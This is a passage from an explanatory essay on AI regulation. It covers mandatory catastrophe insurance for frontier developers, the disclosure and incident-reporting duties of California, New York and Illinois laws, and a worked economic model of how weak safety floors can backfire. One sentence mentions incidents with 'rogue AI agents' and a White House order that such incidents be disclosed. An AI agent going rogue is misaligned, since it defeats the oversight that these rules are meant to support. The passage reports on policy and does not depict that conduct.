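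Trout therefore proposes a law requiring only the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover against specific catastrophes, which the insurer could not exclude. They could not use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would have little reason to challenge its parent's plans. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't. Trout expects little from a law that made thousands of companies buy $100 million of general AI cover, since the insurers would exclude the worst risks and the largest companies would use captives.

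Critics doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout concedes that premiums might depend mainly on a company's size and the industries it sells to. Such premiums would rise as a company sold more AI, which might slow a race, but they would not reward better testing. The threat of losing $2 billion would also hardly change the behaviour of a developer with as much cash as Anthropic. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspectors and the conditions they set, and from any research a mutual funded.

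### What three state laws require

Disclosure laws make it easier for outsiders to see how a company tests, but they don't change the cost of a failure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

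Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until then, developers in all three states can decide for themselves whether to have an outsider check that they followed their frameworks. The audits may bring little improvement if developers choose their own auditors, for the same reasons that New York's garages were lenient.

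A company can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act, and California's maximum is also $1 million for each violation. That is less than a day's revenue for a developer at the RAISE Act's threshold of $500 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Such a fine alone would not deter a company that could save $10 million by skipping tests.

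Publicity could matter more than the fine. In the earlier example, the company skipped those tests when buyers had only a 30 per cent chance of noticing. If disclosure raised that chance to 60 per cent, the company would expect to lose $12 million from damage to its reputation and would run the tests. The fine would add at most $0.6 million to the expected loss. But disclosure would have this effect only if buyers or journalists read the frameworks and cared about what they found, and incident reports go first to the state, not to customers.

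Companies also write their own frameworks. California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding but also gives the company a reason to promise less. A company can also drop a commitment, as Anthropic did in February. Reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly will report late without breaking the rule. Kahn reports that in October the White House ordered the leading developers to disclose all known incidents with rogue AI agents immediately, but this order also doesn't cover incidents that a company hasn't noticed.

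### How a weak rule can lower safety

These three laws apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. Lawmakers could instead set standards for the businesses that adapt those models for hospitals, law firms or banks, because those businesses are the last to work on a product before people use it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such standards can backfire when they are weak.

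In one economic model, a provider first chooses how much to invest in a system's safety and performance. A deployer then improves the system further and sells it, and the two share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or *floor*, for one or both of them. If only the deployer has to meet the floor, the provider can do less safety work and leave the deployer to make up the difference.

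A simple case that leaves out performance shows how this lowers the total. Suppose each point of safety adds $1 million to revenue, which the companies share equally, and *x* points cost a company *x²/100* million dollars.

| Rule | Provider's safety work | Deployer's safety work | Safety of the product | Provider's profit ($m) | Deployer's profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
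| Deployer's product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Provider must reach 30 and final product 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 21 | 21 |

Without a rule, the deployer adds 25 points whatever the provider does, so any work the provider skips will lower the product's safety and the provider's own revenue. With a floor of 40, the provider can do nothing and still count on a product with 40 points. It loses some revenue but saves its whole safety budget. The deployer does much more work but still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market. The rule reduces safety from 50 to 40, even though the product complies with it. In this case, any floor between 37.5 and 50 has the same effect, while a lower one changes nothing.

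The last row shows Laufer and colleagues' other main finding, that two well-chosen floors can make the product safer and both companies richer. Each company would gain if both did more safety work, but neither can rely on the other to do it without a rule that commits them both. They found no case in which a rule on the provider alone backfired, which is encouraging for the three state laws.

The result assumes that the provider moves first and knows how the deployer will respond, that penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rule, and that the regulator can measure safety as a single number. It also assumes there is only one provider, so a deployer that has to do all the safety work can't switch to another. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floors backfire when costs rise with the square of the work and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation.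 The proof still holds if work on performance makes safety cheaper or somewhat more expensive. Weak floors don't backfire in Tsoy's model of one provider and several competing deployers, so the result doesn't apply to AI regulation in general.

In practice, deployers may also be unable to do the work that a provider leaves undone. A hospital can test whether an AI model gives correct advice about its own patients, but it can hardly retrain the model to refuse to help with cyberattacks. If the law required the hospital to do so anyway, the hospital would have to find a provider that had already done the work or stop using the model. Either would put more pressure on providers than the theoretical model allows for, if the regulator could tell whether the work had been done.
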